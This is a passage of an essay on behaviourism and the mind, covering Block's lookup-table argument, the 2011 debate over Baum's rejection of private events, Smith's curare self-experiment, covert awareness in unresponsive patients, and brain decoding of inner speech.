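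The epiphenomenalist replies that a report can be reliable without being caused by what it reports. If two televisions are tuned to the same channel, someone who sees a goal on one can be sure that the other is showing it too, though neither set affects the other. In the same way, if the brain process that produces Paul's words always produces the ache as well, he will say that his tooth aches only when it does.

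This answers the charge that such reports could be true only by luck. But a viewer can check the other television, while no one can check the law that connects the brain process with the ache, because all the evidence for it would consist of reports and beliefs that would be the same if the law were false. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher who takes epiphenomenalism seriously, argued in 1996 that people have better evidence, because they know their experiences by having them and not through any effect. That may be right, but it cannot explain why anyone says so, since under epiphenomenalism experience does not help to produce the words.

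The objection means that nobody's testimony could give another person a reason to believe in epiphenomenal pains, though it does not prove that such pains are impossible. A simpler theory, that the ache is the brain process, makes the same predictions. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam pointed out that identity and correlation leave different questions open. If light only accompanied electromagnetic radiation, physicists would have to ask what light is and why it always occurs with the radiation, but those questions do not arise if light is the radiation. An epiphenomenalist has to answer both questions about pain.

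### Block's lookup table

The X-worlders are evidence that pain requires no particular behaviour, but they leave open whether some behaviour might guarantee a mind. An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent unless it was. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagined something that behaves intelligently without being intelligent.

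Block began with the best behaviourist definition he could find, on which intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. A capacity is a weaker requirement than a disposition, because someone who plays the fool or cannot speak still has the capacity to answer well. People like the X-worlders are therefore no longer counterexamples.

Block imagines a team of programmers who write down every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party always makes sense. The list is finite because only so many sentences can be typed in an hour. To make that party's replies convincing, the programmers might write them as a particular person would, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha. A simple machine stores the list on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random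 and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three lines typed so far, and it continues in this way until the hour is up.

The machine has the capacity that the definition requires, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He accepted that Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours could be intelligent, and ruled out only certain ways of producing an answer.

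Block used a chess example to answer readers who suspect that he had simply given "intelligent" a new meaning. A man named Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other, a trick he found in a comic book. People who learn this stop admiring his chess, even though they are still using "intelligent" in its ordinary sense.

A more obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge makes only 20 remarks and chooses each from just 10,000 sentences, a tiny part of English. The table then needs a reply for each of 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible series of remarks, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block answered that his argument "requires only that the machine be logically possible" (quoted in the notes to a podcast episode, *The Mind as Computer*). Behaviourists had offered an account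 of what intelligence is, and one possible exception is enough to refute it.

This answer succeeds against logical behaviourism. But someone who claims only that good conversation is strong evidence of intelligence can ignore Block's machine, because no table of that size could exist. Anything that keeps up an hour of open conversation must produce its replies by a method that needs less storage, and whether that method amounts to thinking remains an open question.

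Another reply concerns what the machine would do in other circumstances. Unlike a recording of a single conversation, the machine has an answer for whatever else the judge might have said. But its answers run out after an hour, while Aunt Bertha could go on talking. Block pointed out that programmers could in principle prepare a table for a test of any fixed length. An objection in the podcast notes is that any finite imitation must fail in some situation. This is true, but a table covering a whole human lifetime would not fail until after the person it imitated had died.

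*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. This argument requires a behaviourist to find a fault in what the machine says or would say, but Block designed the machine to have no such fault within the time limit.

The difference shows up if someone changes the machine instead of the conversation. If they erase every stored conversation in which the judge asks for the sum of 17 and 5, the machine will still give the right answer for 5 and 17, because it never adds anything. In a person who works out sums, damage that removed one answer would usually remove the other.

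## The dispute among behaviourists over private events, 1979 to 2019

Behaviourists disagreed about whether Skinner's private events belonged in their science. In "Ten Inner Causes" (1979), the psychologist G. E. Zuriff counted ten kinds of inner cause of overt behaviour in Skinner's writings, even though Skinner had spent decades warning psychologists against inner causes.

According to Baum, who quotes the article, Zuriff approved of these causes because their nature was clear, unlike that of mental causes. Zuriff also described psychologists as starting with public stimuli and responses, moving them inside the skin "where necessary", and inferring the properties of the private ones from those of the public ones. Baum objected that this makes private events hypothetical. He argued that supposing a private stimulus when public explanations run out is no better than supposing a mental event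 for the same reason.

In 1984 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* reprinted six of Skinner's papers with commentaries and his replies. In one commentary, the philosopher Keith Gunderson contrasted Skinner's kind of privacy with a kind named after Leibniz, who had imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. Leibniz wrote that a visitor who walked inside would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. An instrument that gets past the skin can observe what is private in Skinner's sense, but Leibniz's visitor is already inside the machine and still cannot find the perception. Skinner's remarks about the rainbow suggest the answer that seeing is something the whole organism does, not an object inside it.

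### Mental but not private

Howard Rachlin titled his commentary "Mental, yes; private, no", which fairly summarises teleological behaviourism, his view that beliefs, desires and pains are long patterns of overt behaviour. "Teleological" refers to Aristotle's final causes, the ends that things serve. In *Editorial*, Schlinger describes the final cause in Rachlin's theory as the whole pattern of behaviour into which a single act fits.

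Baum, whose similar view is called molar behaviourism, gives the example of Tom working in his garden with a shovel. Someone who watches briefly sees Tom dig a hole. Someone who watches longer sees that he is digging a ditch, then that he is laying a pipe, and eventually that he is installing a waterfall. The larger activity explains the digging, and nobody has to suppose an intention inside Tom's head.

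Rachlin and Baum both explain beliefs in terms of patterns of behaviour. Jane, for example, believes the death penalty is wrong if she speaks against it whenever the subject comes up, gives money to campaigners and joins demonstrations. People who watch her long enough can know what she believes as well as she does, and perhaps better, since others' behaviour is easier to observe than one's own. Rachlin said the pattern is the belief. Baum (2011), in *No Need for Private Events in a Science of Behavior*, preferred to say that the pattern leads people, including Jane, to say she has the belief, and that no belief exists apart from this labelling.

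Both versions have trouble explaining a change of mind. Suppose Jane has always supported the death penalty. One evening she reads that her state has executed an innocent man and decides that she has been wrong, but she tells no one. She first speaks against the death penalty a week later. If her belief is the pattern, then either she did not hold it during that week, or she held it because of what she went on to do. The first answer ignores her change of mind that evening, and the second makes her belief during the week depend on later events, including whether she lived long enough to act on it.

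Rachlin also distinguished two kinds of privacy. An event has what he called Privacy A if nobody else observes it but somebody could, and Privacy B if nobody else could ever observe it. Marr, in *Has Radical Behaviorism Lost Its Right to Privacy?*, illustrates Privacy A with the example of writing the article alone in his office. A belief that consists of public acts can have only Privacy A.

Philosophers have asked how a behaviourist can tell a deaf person from a hearing person when both are sitting still in a room where music is playing. The only difference between them seems to be the private experience of the music. Baum answers that nobody can tell them apart at a single moment, but that afterwards only the hearing person will talk about the music. He warns behaviourists not to reply that the hearing person is enjoying the music privately, because that would concede the philosophers'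 point.

This answer explains how other people can find out who heard the music. It does not follow that hearing the music consists in what someone does later. The hearing person can mention the oboe on the way home only because the music affected them at the time in a way it did not affect the deaf person. Hospitals look for such an effect in newborns by playing clicks while the babies sleep and recording the response of the auditory nerve and brainstem through scalp electrodes. Rachlin could fairly have replied that doctors trust these recordings because they predict how children respond to sound when older. But a doctor who records a clear response takes it as evidence about the baby's ears and nerves at the time of the test, whatever the baby does later.

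### Baum's case against private events

By the early 2000s behaviour analysts held a wide range of views on private events. In *Dialogue on private events*, Palmer, Eshelman and colleagues report that most participants were cautious and doubted the value of using private events to interpret behaviour. Others argued that where experiments are impossible, an interpretation guided by laboratory principles is the best science can offer. One participant wanted to regard private events only as physiology and no longer as behaviour.

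Baum's 2011 article took the sceptical side much further, and *The Behavior Analyst* published it with five commentaries and his reply. He began by rejecting dualism, the view that the world contains an immaterial mind as well as matter. He compared psychology with early Greek science. A Babylonian myth credited the god Marduk with creating land and water, while Thales tried to explain the earth, rain and stars without a god. Baum thought a science of behaviour had to leave out the mind just as Thales had left out gods, because nobody can say how something immaterial would move a body.

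Baum then argued that behaviourists conflate two senses of "private". In one sense, a thought is private in principle, so that no one else could ever know it. Some behaviourists had tried to make this harmless by defining a private event as one with an audience of one. Baum replied that his singing would then be private when he was alone and public when his wife could hear it, which is not what anyone means by the privacy of thought. He concluded that events private in principle would bring dualism back, because nobody could say how they affected public behaviour.

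In the other sense, thoughts are private only by accident, and a good enough instrument would reveal them. Baum considered this the only position open to a radical behaviourist.

He infers dualism from privacy too quickly. Physicists think that no signal can escape from inside a black hole, but they do not conclude that events there involve a second kind of stuff. His argument about causes is stronger. If a private event affects what someone says, the remark is evidence of the event, and other people can in principle detect it, if only indirectly. An event that nobody could ever detect would have to make no difference to public behaviour, just as the sound of Huxley's steam whistle makes no difference to the engine. So a behaviourist who wants private events to explain behaviour has to accept that they are detectable somehow.

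Baum argued that even accidentally private events were not useful. He distinguished the function of behaviour (why it occurs) from its mechanism (how it occurs). If physiologists find that a hormone makes canaries build nests, someone still has to discover what releases the hormone (such as the longer days of spring) and how natural selection produced birds that respond in this way. He thought scientists should study function first, because they need to know what they are explaining before they can look for its mechanism.

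Baum treated thoughts similarly. In one of his examples, Tom needs to get to the airport, but his car will not start. He thinks "Mary owes me a favour" and phones her for a lift. In line with Skinner's 1969 notes, Baum says that the thought does not cause the call, particularly if nobody observes it, and that Tom's history with Mary explains both the thought and the call.

The example does not settle whether that is true of Tom, which is a question of fact. Tom may have another friend, Peter, who owes him just as large a favour. If Tom phones whichever friend he thinks of first, his history explains why he phones one of the two, but the thought determines which one. A behaviourist would have to find some further event in Tom's surroundings that favoured Mary.

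Baum leaves private events out mainly because he thinks psychologists are tempted to suppose them only when they look at too short a stretch of behaviour. When Tom stops digging and leans on his shovel, an onlooker may suppose that he is thinking about the waterfall, but he may equally be resting or thinking about lunch. If he soon starts digging again, he was engaged in the same project throughout, and Baum says that the pause hardly matters. In another version, Tom resumes digging in a different direction and, when asked why, says that he hit a buried electric cable and had to go round it. For Baum, the cable, a public object, explains both the new direction and Tom's remark, and anything Tom said to himself was "neither causal nor essential".

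The longer view prevents some bad guesses about what Tom is doing. But the cable would not have stopped Tom from giving up or calling an electrician, and Baum has no evidence that Tom would have found the same way round without thinking. Someone could test this by giving people a task that needs planning and distracting some of them during the pause. If the distracted people did worse, what happens in a pause would affect the extended activity that Baum considers the proper subject of psychology.

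Baum also appealed to evolution. He argued that private thoughts and feelings cannot affect how many offspring an animal leaves, because only its dealings with the environment can do that. He added that practical people care only about public behaviour. A safety engineer, for example, wants people to buckle their seat belts, not merely to approve of them. But the canary's hormone is inside the canary, and Baum himself says that natural selection shaped the mechanism. Selection can act on an inner state through the behaviour it leads to, so the evolutionary argument works only if it assumes what Baum needed to prove, that thoughts do not affect behaviour.

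### The antiprivacy machine on trial

Baum pictured his antiprivacy machine as a helmet connected to a monitor. When the wearer thinks "Who am I?", those words appear on the screen. He found three problems with relying on it.

One objection is that no machine that makes thoughts observable exists, and perhaps none will, so a behaviourist who says that thoughts are observable in principle is relying on faith. Building such a machine could prove the claim, but no number of failed attempts could disprove it. Another objection is that the machine would be confined to the laboratory.

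Baum considered the remaining problem the biggest. He imagined the machine in a courtroom. The monitor shows the words "I shot the sheriff", and the wearer says that he never thought any such thing. Baum asked what an onlooker could do then, apart from insisting that the wearer was lying. In his view, the machine would always need the wearer to confirm its output, and would therefore be no more reliable than introspection. (The court would have a further difficulty, since the same words might appear for an innocent man with the song in his head.)

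This underestimates how instruments become independent of the people who first check them. People originally judged thermometers partly by whether the readings matched how hot or cold things felt. They later trusted thermometers over feelings, because different thermometers gave matching readings, which also fit events such as freezing and boiling. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but people now say its temperature has hardly changed and the feeling is misleading.

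Marr, a behaviour analyst at Georgia Tech, doubted that anyone would build the machine but described how to test it. The wearer could ask "Who am I?" aloud while the screen showed the words, then repeat the question more and more quietly until no listener could hear it. If the words kept appearing, this would be evidence that the machine also worked for silent speech. The evidence would be incomplete because the wearers would be trying to say particular words to themselves, and the machine might still fail on stray thoughts.

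David Palmer, another commentator, compared the machine with other instruments that amplify behaviour until people can observe it. To judge from Baum's reply, Palmer also pointed out that people deny public acts. Baum answered that witnesses can contradict someone who denies a public act, whereas nobody could corroborate the thought. Yet Baum himself says that onlookers judge whether a footballer is faking an injury by watching whether he limps later. They could check the machine in the same way. If the screen shows "I'll leave by the back door" and the wearer denies the thought but leaves that way a few minutes later, the onlookers have some reason to believe the screen, and a very good reason if this happens a hundred times.

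*On the “Strength” of Behavior* takes up Baum's question about the wearer who disagrees with the printout, and adds that anyone who thinks such a machine possible is committed to neural identity theory, which identifies private behaviour with events in the nervous system. That seems too strong, because the machine could work if certain neural events reliably accompanied certain thoughts, even if the two were distinct. A smoke detector can likewise detect a fire although smoke and fire are different things. If the neural events and thoughts were distinct, though, the machine's designers would have to explain why they always went together.

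### What the pigeons were responding to

Baum also reinterpreted an experiment that David Lubinski and Travis Thompson reported in 1993. Hungry pigeons received one of two drugs before each session. Pecking one key earned food after drug A, and pecking the other earned food after drug B. The pigeons learned to peck the correct key. Lubinski and Thompson concluded that the birds were responding to the different private feelings the drugs produced.

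Baum compared this with a common laboratory task in which a pigeon sees a red or green light and then, sometimes after a delay, has to peck the key that goes with that colour. He thought it enough to say that the bird distinguishes red from green, without supposing, as a psychologist might, that it keeps a private copy of the light. In the same way, he argued, the drugged birds distinguish drug A from drug B, and the experimenter knows which one they have had. Changes in the pigeon's body are useless for explaining its behaviour as long as nobody measures them.

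The comparison leaves out a difference between lights and drugs. Both the experimenter and the pigeon can see a red light, but only the experimenter can identify the drug by its label. The drug affects the pigeon's choice only by first changing something in its body.

This difference matters for prediction. In a 1987 study, Lubinski and Thompson trained pigeons with cocaine, the sedative pentobarbital and salt water. The birds' performance carried over to two drugs they had not met in training, amphetamine and the tranquilliser chlordiazepoxide. A pharmacologist who knows that amphetamine acts much like cocaine in the brain can predict what a bird should do after amphetamine, but not from only a list of which key had earned food after which training drug. Baum could add to his account that birds respond alike to drugs with similar effects on the body, but his explanation would then mention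 those effects.

Marr made a related point with an electric circuit. Connecting a battery to a wire produces a magnetic field around the wire, and an onlooker sees the connection. But an explanation that mentions only the connection leaves out the moving charges and the properties of the battery that make the field possible. He thought Baum's description of the pigeon experiment was similarly incomplete and took too little account of the enormous literature on how animals tell drugs apart.

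None of this shows that the pigeons felt anything. A bird could use a bodily state as a signal without having a feeling, and Lubinski and Thompson's word "private" covers both cases. Baum was right to object to inferring feelings from correct pecking, but the pecking is hard to explain without the bodily state.

### Neptune and the fake diamond

According to Schlinger, every commentator except Rachlin disagreed with most of Baum's arguments. Charles Catania complained that Baum had misdescribed Skinner. Catania and Philip Hineline wanted to study behaviour on both short and long timescales. Marr, Hineline and Palmer rejected the claim that private events have no place in science because nobody can observe them.

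Palmer compared private events with Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846 after calculating its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Nobody had identified it as a planet before then, but it was already affecting Uranus. Marr listed many other things that scientists know only indirectly, including electrons, the interior of stars and the origin of life.

Marr added that Baum's own preferred explanations depend on inference, because Baum explains what people do by their histories, which psychologists have usually not witnessed. Marr compared this to inferring what a living dinosaur was like from its bones. Hineline seems to have made a similar objection.

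Baum replied that his critics had confused the unobserved with the unobservable. Observing Neptune took only more effort and a better instrument, and somebody could have watched a person's history as it happened. A private event, in his view, is one that other people cannot observe by any means. Because he thought this difference was crucial, he dismissed Skinner's claim that private events are just like public ones except for being private. He considered it like saying that a fake diamond is just like a real one except for being fake.

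He also argued that astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from a precise theory, while no theory limits what a psychologist may say about private events. He asked, for example, how long it takes to have a private thought. He compared such speculation to the belief that a soul leaves the body at death, and to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released.

But if a good theory can justify belief in electrons that nobody has seen, then being unseen does not disqualify a cause. Baum's complaint is that psychologists lack a good theory of thoughts, which is a different objection from saying that thoughts are unseen. His example of phlogiston supports this distinction, though he did not intend it to. Chemists rejected phlogiston because they weighed what burned and what was left and found that oxygen explained the results better, not because phlogiston was hidden.

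Psychologists can put limits on private events in the same way. In 1962 Thomas Landauer had people recite familiar sequences such as the alphabet, both aloud and silently, and found that the two took about the same time. He had to trust people's signals that they had finished, but the result answers Baum's question for one kind of thought. Skinner's view would predict this result if silent speech is speech on a smaller scale.

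Palmer and Marr also brought up mental arithmetic. Marr imagined being asked to multiply 25 by 36, which he might do aloud or silently. He saw no reason to think that the silent calculation followed different principles, and he used Palmer's word "uniformity" for this assumption. Baum replied that a person can solve such a puzzle in many ways, that nobody will ever know which one the person used, and that speculating about it is futile.

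Trying to work out how someone did a calculation in their head can be less futile when they make mistakes. One way to multiply 25 by 36 is to take 25 × 4 = 100 and then 100 × 9 = 900. Another is to add 25 × 30 = 750 and 25 × 6 = 150. A person who answers 750 has probably used the second method and forgotten to add the 150. One such answer proves little, but a pattern of errors and delays over many problems could make one method far more likely than the other. All of this evidence is public, and a behaviourist can use it to predict which problems the person will get wrong next.

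Another question is whether an event with only one observer counts as unobserved. *Response*, a reply to a behaviourist critic by researchers who study inner experience, discusses a woman called Susan who pictures her boyfriend. Nobody else could have that picture, but the paper argues that Susan apprehends it directly, so its privacy makes the science difficult but not impossible. Baum would answer that people lie about such things, make mistakes and change their stories. These are good reasons to distrust a single report, but psychologists can often check reports against other evidence, as they can with memories of public events.

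### Whether thoughts are inside the skin

Baum accepted some events inside the body, such as neural events, glandular secretions and muscle contractions. He wrote that these are like Neptune because scientists can measure them. He held that "thoughts, feelings, and sensations", by contrast, are not located within the skin and can never become public. He also distinguished remarks prompted by stomach contractions, which are physical events in the body, from remarks prompted by frustration, which he called an imaginary event.

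This does not fit well with Baum's original article in the same issue, where he listed "subvocal speech (i.e., thinking)" among the events within the skin and said that all of them were possibly measurable and therefore possibly public. If thinking is silent speech, and an instrument can measure silent speech, then it can measure at least some thoughts.

Baum could remove the inconsistency by saying that the everyday word "thought" labels only public patterns, not silent speech or any other inner event. This would fit his account of Jane's belief. But the antiprivacy machine would then fail because it had nothing to detect, and the wearer's testimony would not matter. Baum would also be denying that thoughts exist as inner events, although he had said that private events might or might not exist and were irrelevant either way.

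Alternatively, Baum could accept that thoughts happen but deny that they are neural events. He would then have to explain what they are, and if they are neither public behaviour nor anything in the body, his view sounds very much like the dualism he wanted to avoid. But if a thought is a neural event, a scientist who measures the right neural event has measured the thought, even without knowing it. So Baum must decide what a thought is before he can separate measurable neural events from unmeasurable thoughts, and he cannot settle that by considering what is observable.

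He might still say that a neural recording alone is not enough to tell what the person is thinking. This is true, and scientists would have to learn how recordings correspond to thoughts from cases in which they had other evidence. But this is a problem of interpreting a measurement, and astronomers had to solve the same kind of problem with the sun's spectrum.

Marr described experiments in which monkeys learned to operate a device connected to cells in the parts of their brains that control movement. At first their muscles also made the appropriate movements, but these eventually disappeared, and the monkeys went on operating the device without them. Baum defines behaviour as an organism's dealings with its environment, and assumes that all the behaviour that matters is public. In these experiments, an event inside the monkey changes the environment without the monkey moving its body. Baum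 can count the activity of the cells as a measurable neural event, but by his definition it also looks like behaviour.

### Private events and mental events after 2011

Sam Leigland defended Skinner against both Rachlin and Baum in "Contingency Horizon" (2014). The title is Leigland's term for the four ways Skinner said a community can teach people to talk about private events. Leigland used research from behaviour analysis and general experimental psychology to argue that private events affect public behaviour, and proposed studying the two together on several timescales. He accepted Baum's point that behaviour forms long patterns, but not the conclusion that private events are irrelevant to them. For example, a person's years-long campaign against the death penalty may have begun with a private thought.

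In "Suing for Peace in the War Against Mentalism" (2019), José Burgos and Peter Killeen argued that observability cannot separate private events, which radical behaviourists had long accepted, from mental events, which they rejected. A toothache and a belief are both hidden from onlookers. If behaviourists may infer the toothache from groans and a swollen cheek, they cannot object to the belief merely because it is also inferred. If they accept the toothache because an instrument might one day reveal it, they need some other reason to say that no instrument could reveal the belief.

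Baum had seen the same problem in Zuriff's list of inner causes, and wanted to exclude private events along with mental ones. One could just as reasonably let psychologists propose both kinds, provided that their proposals lead to falsifiable predictions. Skinner's followers could still say that private events obey the laws of public behaviour and that beliefs, as other psychologists describe them, do not. That is a hypothesis about how inner events work. Experiments like Landauer's can support it for silent speech, but they do not settle whether it holds for other inner events.

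## Awareness without behaviour and the reading of thoughts, 1947 to 2026

Experiments can partly answer whether a mental state can exist without any behaviour and whether instruments can detect it. In his 1920 paper, Watson suggested testing whether deaf people who sign think with their hands by tying a signer's arms and fingers and setting the signer an arithmetic problem. He added that the experimenter would probably also have to restrain the head, the muscles between the ribs and, if possible, the eyes.

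### A paralysed volunteer

Curare, a plant extract that hunters in Central and South America used on prey, causes paralysis by blocking the signal from nerve to muscle. In the 1940s some anaesthetists gave it to surgical patients without a sedative because they believed it also made people unconscious. The American anaesthetist Scott Smith was alarmed by this practice and had colleagues paralyse him to test whether it did.

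The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* gives the timeline. The infusion began at 2:11 pm on 10 January 1946, with electrodes on Smith's scalp. By 2:20 he could not speak, but he could still nod and twitch his fingers. At 2:26 he was answering questions correctly with the movements he had left, and he could feel pain. Then he lost those movements and the ability to breathe. His colleagues put a tube in his windpipe at 2:45 and gave him an antidote at 2:51. The report, published in 1947, concluded that the drug has no effect on the brain. Thirty years later Smith still remembered the panic, and said he would have given anything for one deep breath.

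His evidence for the last part of the experiment is his later report, but the other people in the room could check it against what they had said and done. He could describe those minutes only because he had taken in what was happening while he could not move.

If thinking consists of small muscular movements, Smith's should have stopped when curare paralysed him. The psychologists Gary Oppenheim and Gary Dell wrote that the experiment proved Watson's idea false. Endicott (2024), in *Inner speech and the body error theory*, partly disagrees. He thinks the "voice in the head" is an illusion that arises when the brain mixes slight activity in the speech muscles with quiet sounds such as breathing. He rejects behaviourism, but his theory depends on activity in those muscles. He points out that Smith's colleagues recorded activity in his brain and heart but not in his speech muscles, and that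 researchers have found faint muscle activity in animals under curare. No one asked Smith to talk to himself, so he may have been thinking without words, as many people do.

That last point protects Endicott's theory but not Watson's. If Smith was thinking without silent words or any substitute for them, Watson was wrong about thinking. The point about faint muscle activity helps Watson more. He also had another possible defence, because he had written in 1920 that a mutilated man "thinks with the remaining parts left in his care", and curare spares the heart and the glands. Yet in the same passage Watson compared thinking to tennis, saying that cutting a few muscles in a good player's right arm reduces him almost to a novice. By that comparison, Smith's thinking should have collapsed as his muscles failed, but it apparently did not.

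Watson was right that silent speech often reaches the muscles. Endicott describes an experiment in which Frank McGuigan and Andrew Dollins recorded electrical activity while people read letters silently. The lips, which people use to pronounce "P", were active for "P" but not "T", and the tongue was active for "T" but not "P". A wearable device called AlterEgo, roughly the instrument Watson thought was far off, picks up such signals from the face and translates them into the intended words with 92% accuracy.

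### Tennis in the scanner

Smith recovered and told his story, but some people with severe brain injuries cannot. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. They put her in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking around her house for 30 seconds at a time. Imagining tennis activated a region involved in planning movement, and imagining the walk activated regions involved in navigation. The researchers could not statistically distinguish her results from those of 12 healthy volunteers.

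Critics replied that the words "tennis" and "house" might have set off this activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) answered in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur in areas that process words. The patient's activity lasted the full 30 seconds, until she heard the cue to rest. They also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" with no instruction to imagine anything, and found no significant sustained activity. One volunteer is very little evidence for a general claim. The duration of the patient's activity is more convincing, because she had to stop on one cue as well as start on another.

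Another objection was that the test detects will rather than experience. *It is time to combine the two main traditions* replies that willing something is itself a conscious experience, and that the patient first had to understand the command, but it concedes that a brain might do all this with no experience at all. In a report on the 2006 study in The Psychologist magazine, the neurologist Lionel Naccache asks why a conscious patient with undamaged motor pathways would make no deliberate movement, a question that a scan alone cannot answer.

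Martin Monti and colleagues tested 54 patients in 2010 and found five who could produce the two patterns on request. They then told one of the five to imagine tennis for "yes" and the house for "no", and asked him six questions about his family and life. He answered five correctly, and on the sixth the scanner showed almost no activity. Nobody had managed to communicate with him at the bedside. The questions did not contain the word "tennis", so an automatic reaction to that word would not have produced the right answers.

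*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest study. Six centres examined 353 adults using fMRI, electrodes on the scalp (EEG) or both. Of the 241 who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed commands during fMRI or EEG. The tasks included imagining playing tennis and trying to open and close a hand.

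Just over half of these 60 patients had shown some other sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The remaining 28 or so had seemed entirely unconscious. They were one in five of the roughly 140 patients in the study who seemed that way.

The brain tests also miss many patients who can follow commands. Of the 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside, only 43 did so on fMRI or EEG. The tests require minutes of concentration, and the centres set strict thresholds to avoid false positives. A patient who shows no response on these tests may therefore still be aware.

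fMRI and EEG results agreed barely more often than chance would predict, and the share of hidden responders ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness fluctuates and that the two methods may measure different things. False alarms probably don't explain all 60 responders. If every one of the 241 patients had taken two tests, and one test in twenty gave a false alarm, about 24 patients would have responded by chance. But a family has less reason to trust one patient's positive result than the group figures suggest. The 25% figure also can't be applied to such patients everywhere, because the long-term patients in the sample had survived and reached a specialist centre.

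Independent tests can help when assessing a single patient. *Leveraging meaning-induced neural dynamics to detect covert cognition via EEG* describes two adolescents who had already passed an EEG test that asked them to try to move. Their brains also responded to the meaning of words when they listened to ordinary speech. Trying to move and following a story are different abilities, so a fault in one test would be unlikely to produce both results.

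### Whether a brain response is behaviour

None of these researchers set out to refute behaviourism. The obvious behaviourist reply to them is that the patient heard a command and responded to it. On this view, the response happened in the brain instead of the arm, but the scanner made it publicly observable, and psychologists can explain it by the command and the patient's years of learning to do as people asked.

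Overskeid gives examples that could support this reply, but does not make it. If a machine records a rat pressing a lever in an empty room, nobody calls the press a private event. Nor would anyone call a fish private because it lives in a pond inside a sealed cave, where only a camera can see it. Overskeid thinks the line between public and private is often hard to find now that computers can decode what people imagine, intend and remember from brain scans.

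Skinner, who already counted private events as behaviour, could have welcomed the reply. It does not help Rachlin or Baum, who identified mental life with overt behaviour. The 28 patients had no overt behaviour of the relevant kind, and some patients like them never recover to describe their experience. They are the closest real cases to the people Putnam and Strawson imagined. If imagining tennis counts as behaviour, the claim that there is no mind without behaviour rules out very little, because any brain process that an instrument can detect might count too.

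### Decoding what people hear and say to themselves

A person who answers by imagining tennis or a house in a scanner can give one "yes" or "no" at a time. Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas tried to decode continuous language in 2023. Three people each listened to about 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. Blood flow changes too slowly for anyone to pick out single words, so the researchers trained a program to predict how each person's brain would respond to a given passage. For each new scan, a language model generated wordings, and the program kept those whose predicted responses best fitted the recording.

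The decoder usually produced a paraphrase. When a speaker in one story said she did not have her driver's licence yet, it produced a sentence about someone who had not started learning to drive. The output was closer in meaning to the story than expected by chance 72% to 82% of the time. The method also worked when people silently told a story themselves, though less well.

The decoder worked only if the listeners cooperated. A decoder trained on other people's brain recordings did barely better than chance, and listeners could disrupt the decoding by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

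Decoding without surgery has mostly dealt with words that people read or hear. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used recordings from 723 people, taken with EEG or sensors that measure the brain's magnetic fields. Their program could identify some words that had not been in its training data. Reading was easier to decode than listening, and the results kept improving with more data.

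Electrodes inside the brain can pick up silent speech more directly. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, two paralysed people silently said one of eight real or made-up words. A decoder identified the word 79% of the time for one person but only 23% for the other. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, went on to decode whole sentences. Their four participants had little or no intelligible speech because of a stroke or the nerve disease ALS, and already had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Three of them silently spoke sentences shown on a screen. The decoder got 14% to 33% of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two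 of them tried. All three preferred silent speech to trying to speak aloud, which tired them.

Silent words produced much the same pattern of brain activity as words the participants tried to say, but the activity was weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode silent speech better than chance. This fits Skinner's suggestion that talking to oneself is speech on a smaller scale, although the smaller-scale activity was found in the brain.

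The fourth participant could voluntarily move only his eyes. In most of the tests, recordings from his brain still showed which of seven words he was silently saying. Kunz and colleagues were studying communication, not Watson's theory. Their result is still a harder case for Watson than Smith's, because they did ask for inner speech. The result does not completely rule out faint activity in the participant's speech muscles.

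A device that decodes attempted speech might also pick up silent speech that the user wants to keep private, so Kunz and colleagues tried two safeguards. They trained a decoder to treat silent speech as silence, which worked on recorded data. They also built a silent-speech decoder that stayed locked until the user thought of a keyword. In tests with one participant, it correctly identified whether she had thought of the keyword 98.75% of the time.

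### Baum's three objections

Baum's first objection to his antiprivacy machine was that nobody had built one, so belief in it was a matter of faith. Such machines now exist for sentences people deliberately say to themselves, but not for most other thoughts. When Kunz and colleagues asked people to think about, for instance, a favourite film quotation, the decoder's output was mostly gibberish. They add that thoughts that never take the form of words may be impossible to decode from this part of the brain.

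Baum also expected the machine to stay in the laboratory. Kunz and colleagues mention a man with ALS who uses a speech implant in daily life, but it decodes his attempts to speak, not his silent speech. Using such a machine on other people would require brain surgery or hours in a scanner, so Baum is right for now.

His most serious objection was that only the wearer could confirm what appeared on the screen. For most of these results, researchers check the decoder without asking the person to confirm its output. They choose a sentence, ask the person to say it silently, and compare the output with it, using recordings kept out of training. They have to trust the person to follow the instruction, but someone who ignored it would make the decoder look worse than it is, and lying afterwards could not make the decoder produce the right sentence.

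A language model can write plausible sentences whatever the brain is doing, so a good match can mislead if most of the sentence comes from the model. *Brain-CLIPLM* describes a system that extracts a few keywords from EEG and has a language model build a sentence around them. Its developers therefore ran comparisons to test whether the recordings added anything to what the model would have guessed, and report that the recordings did.

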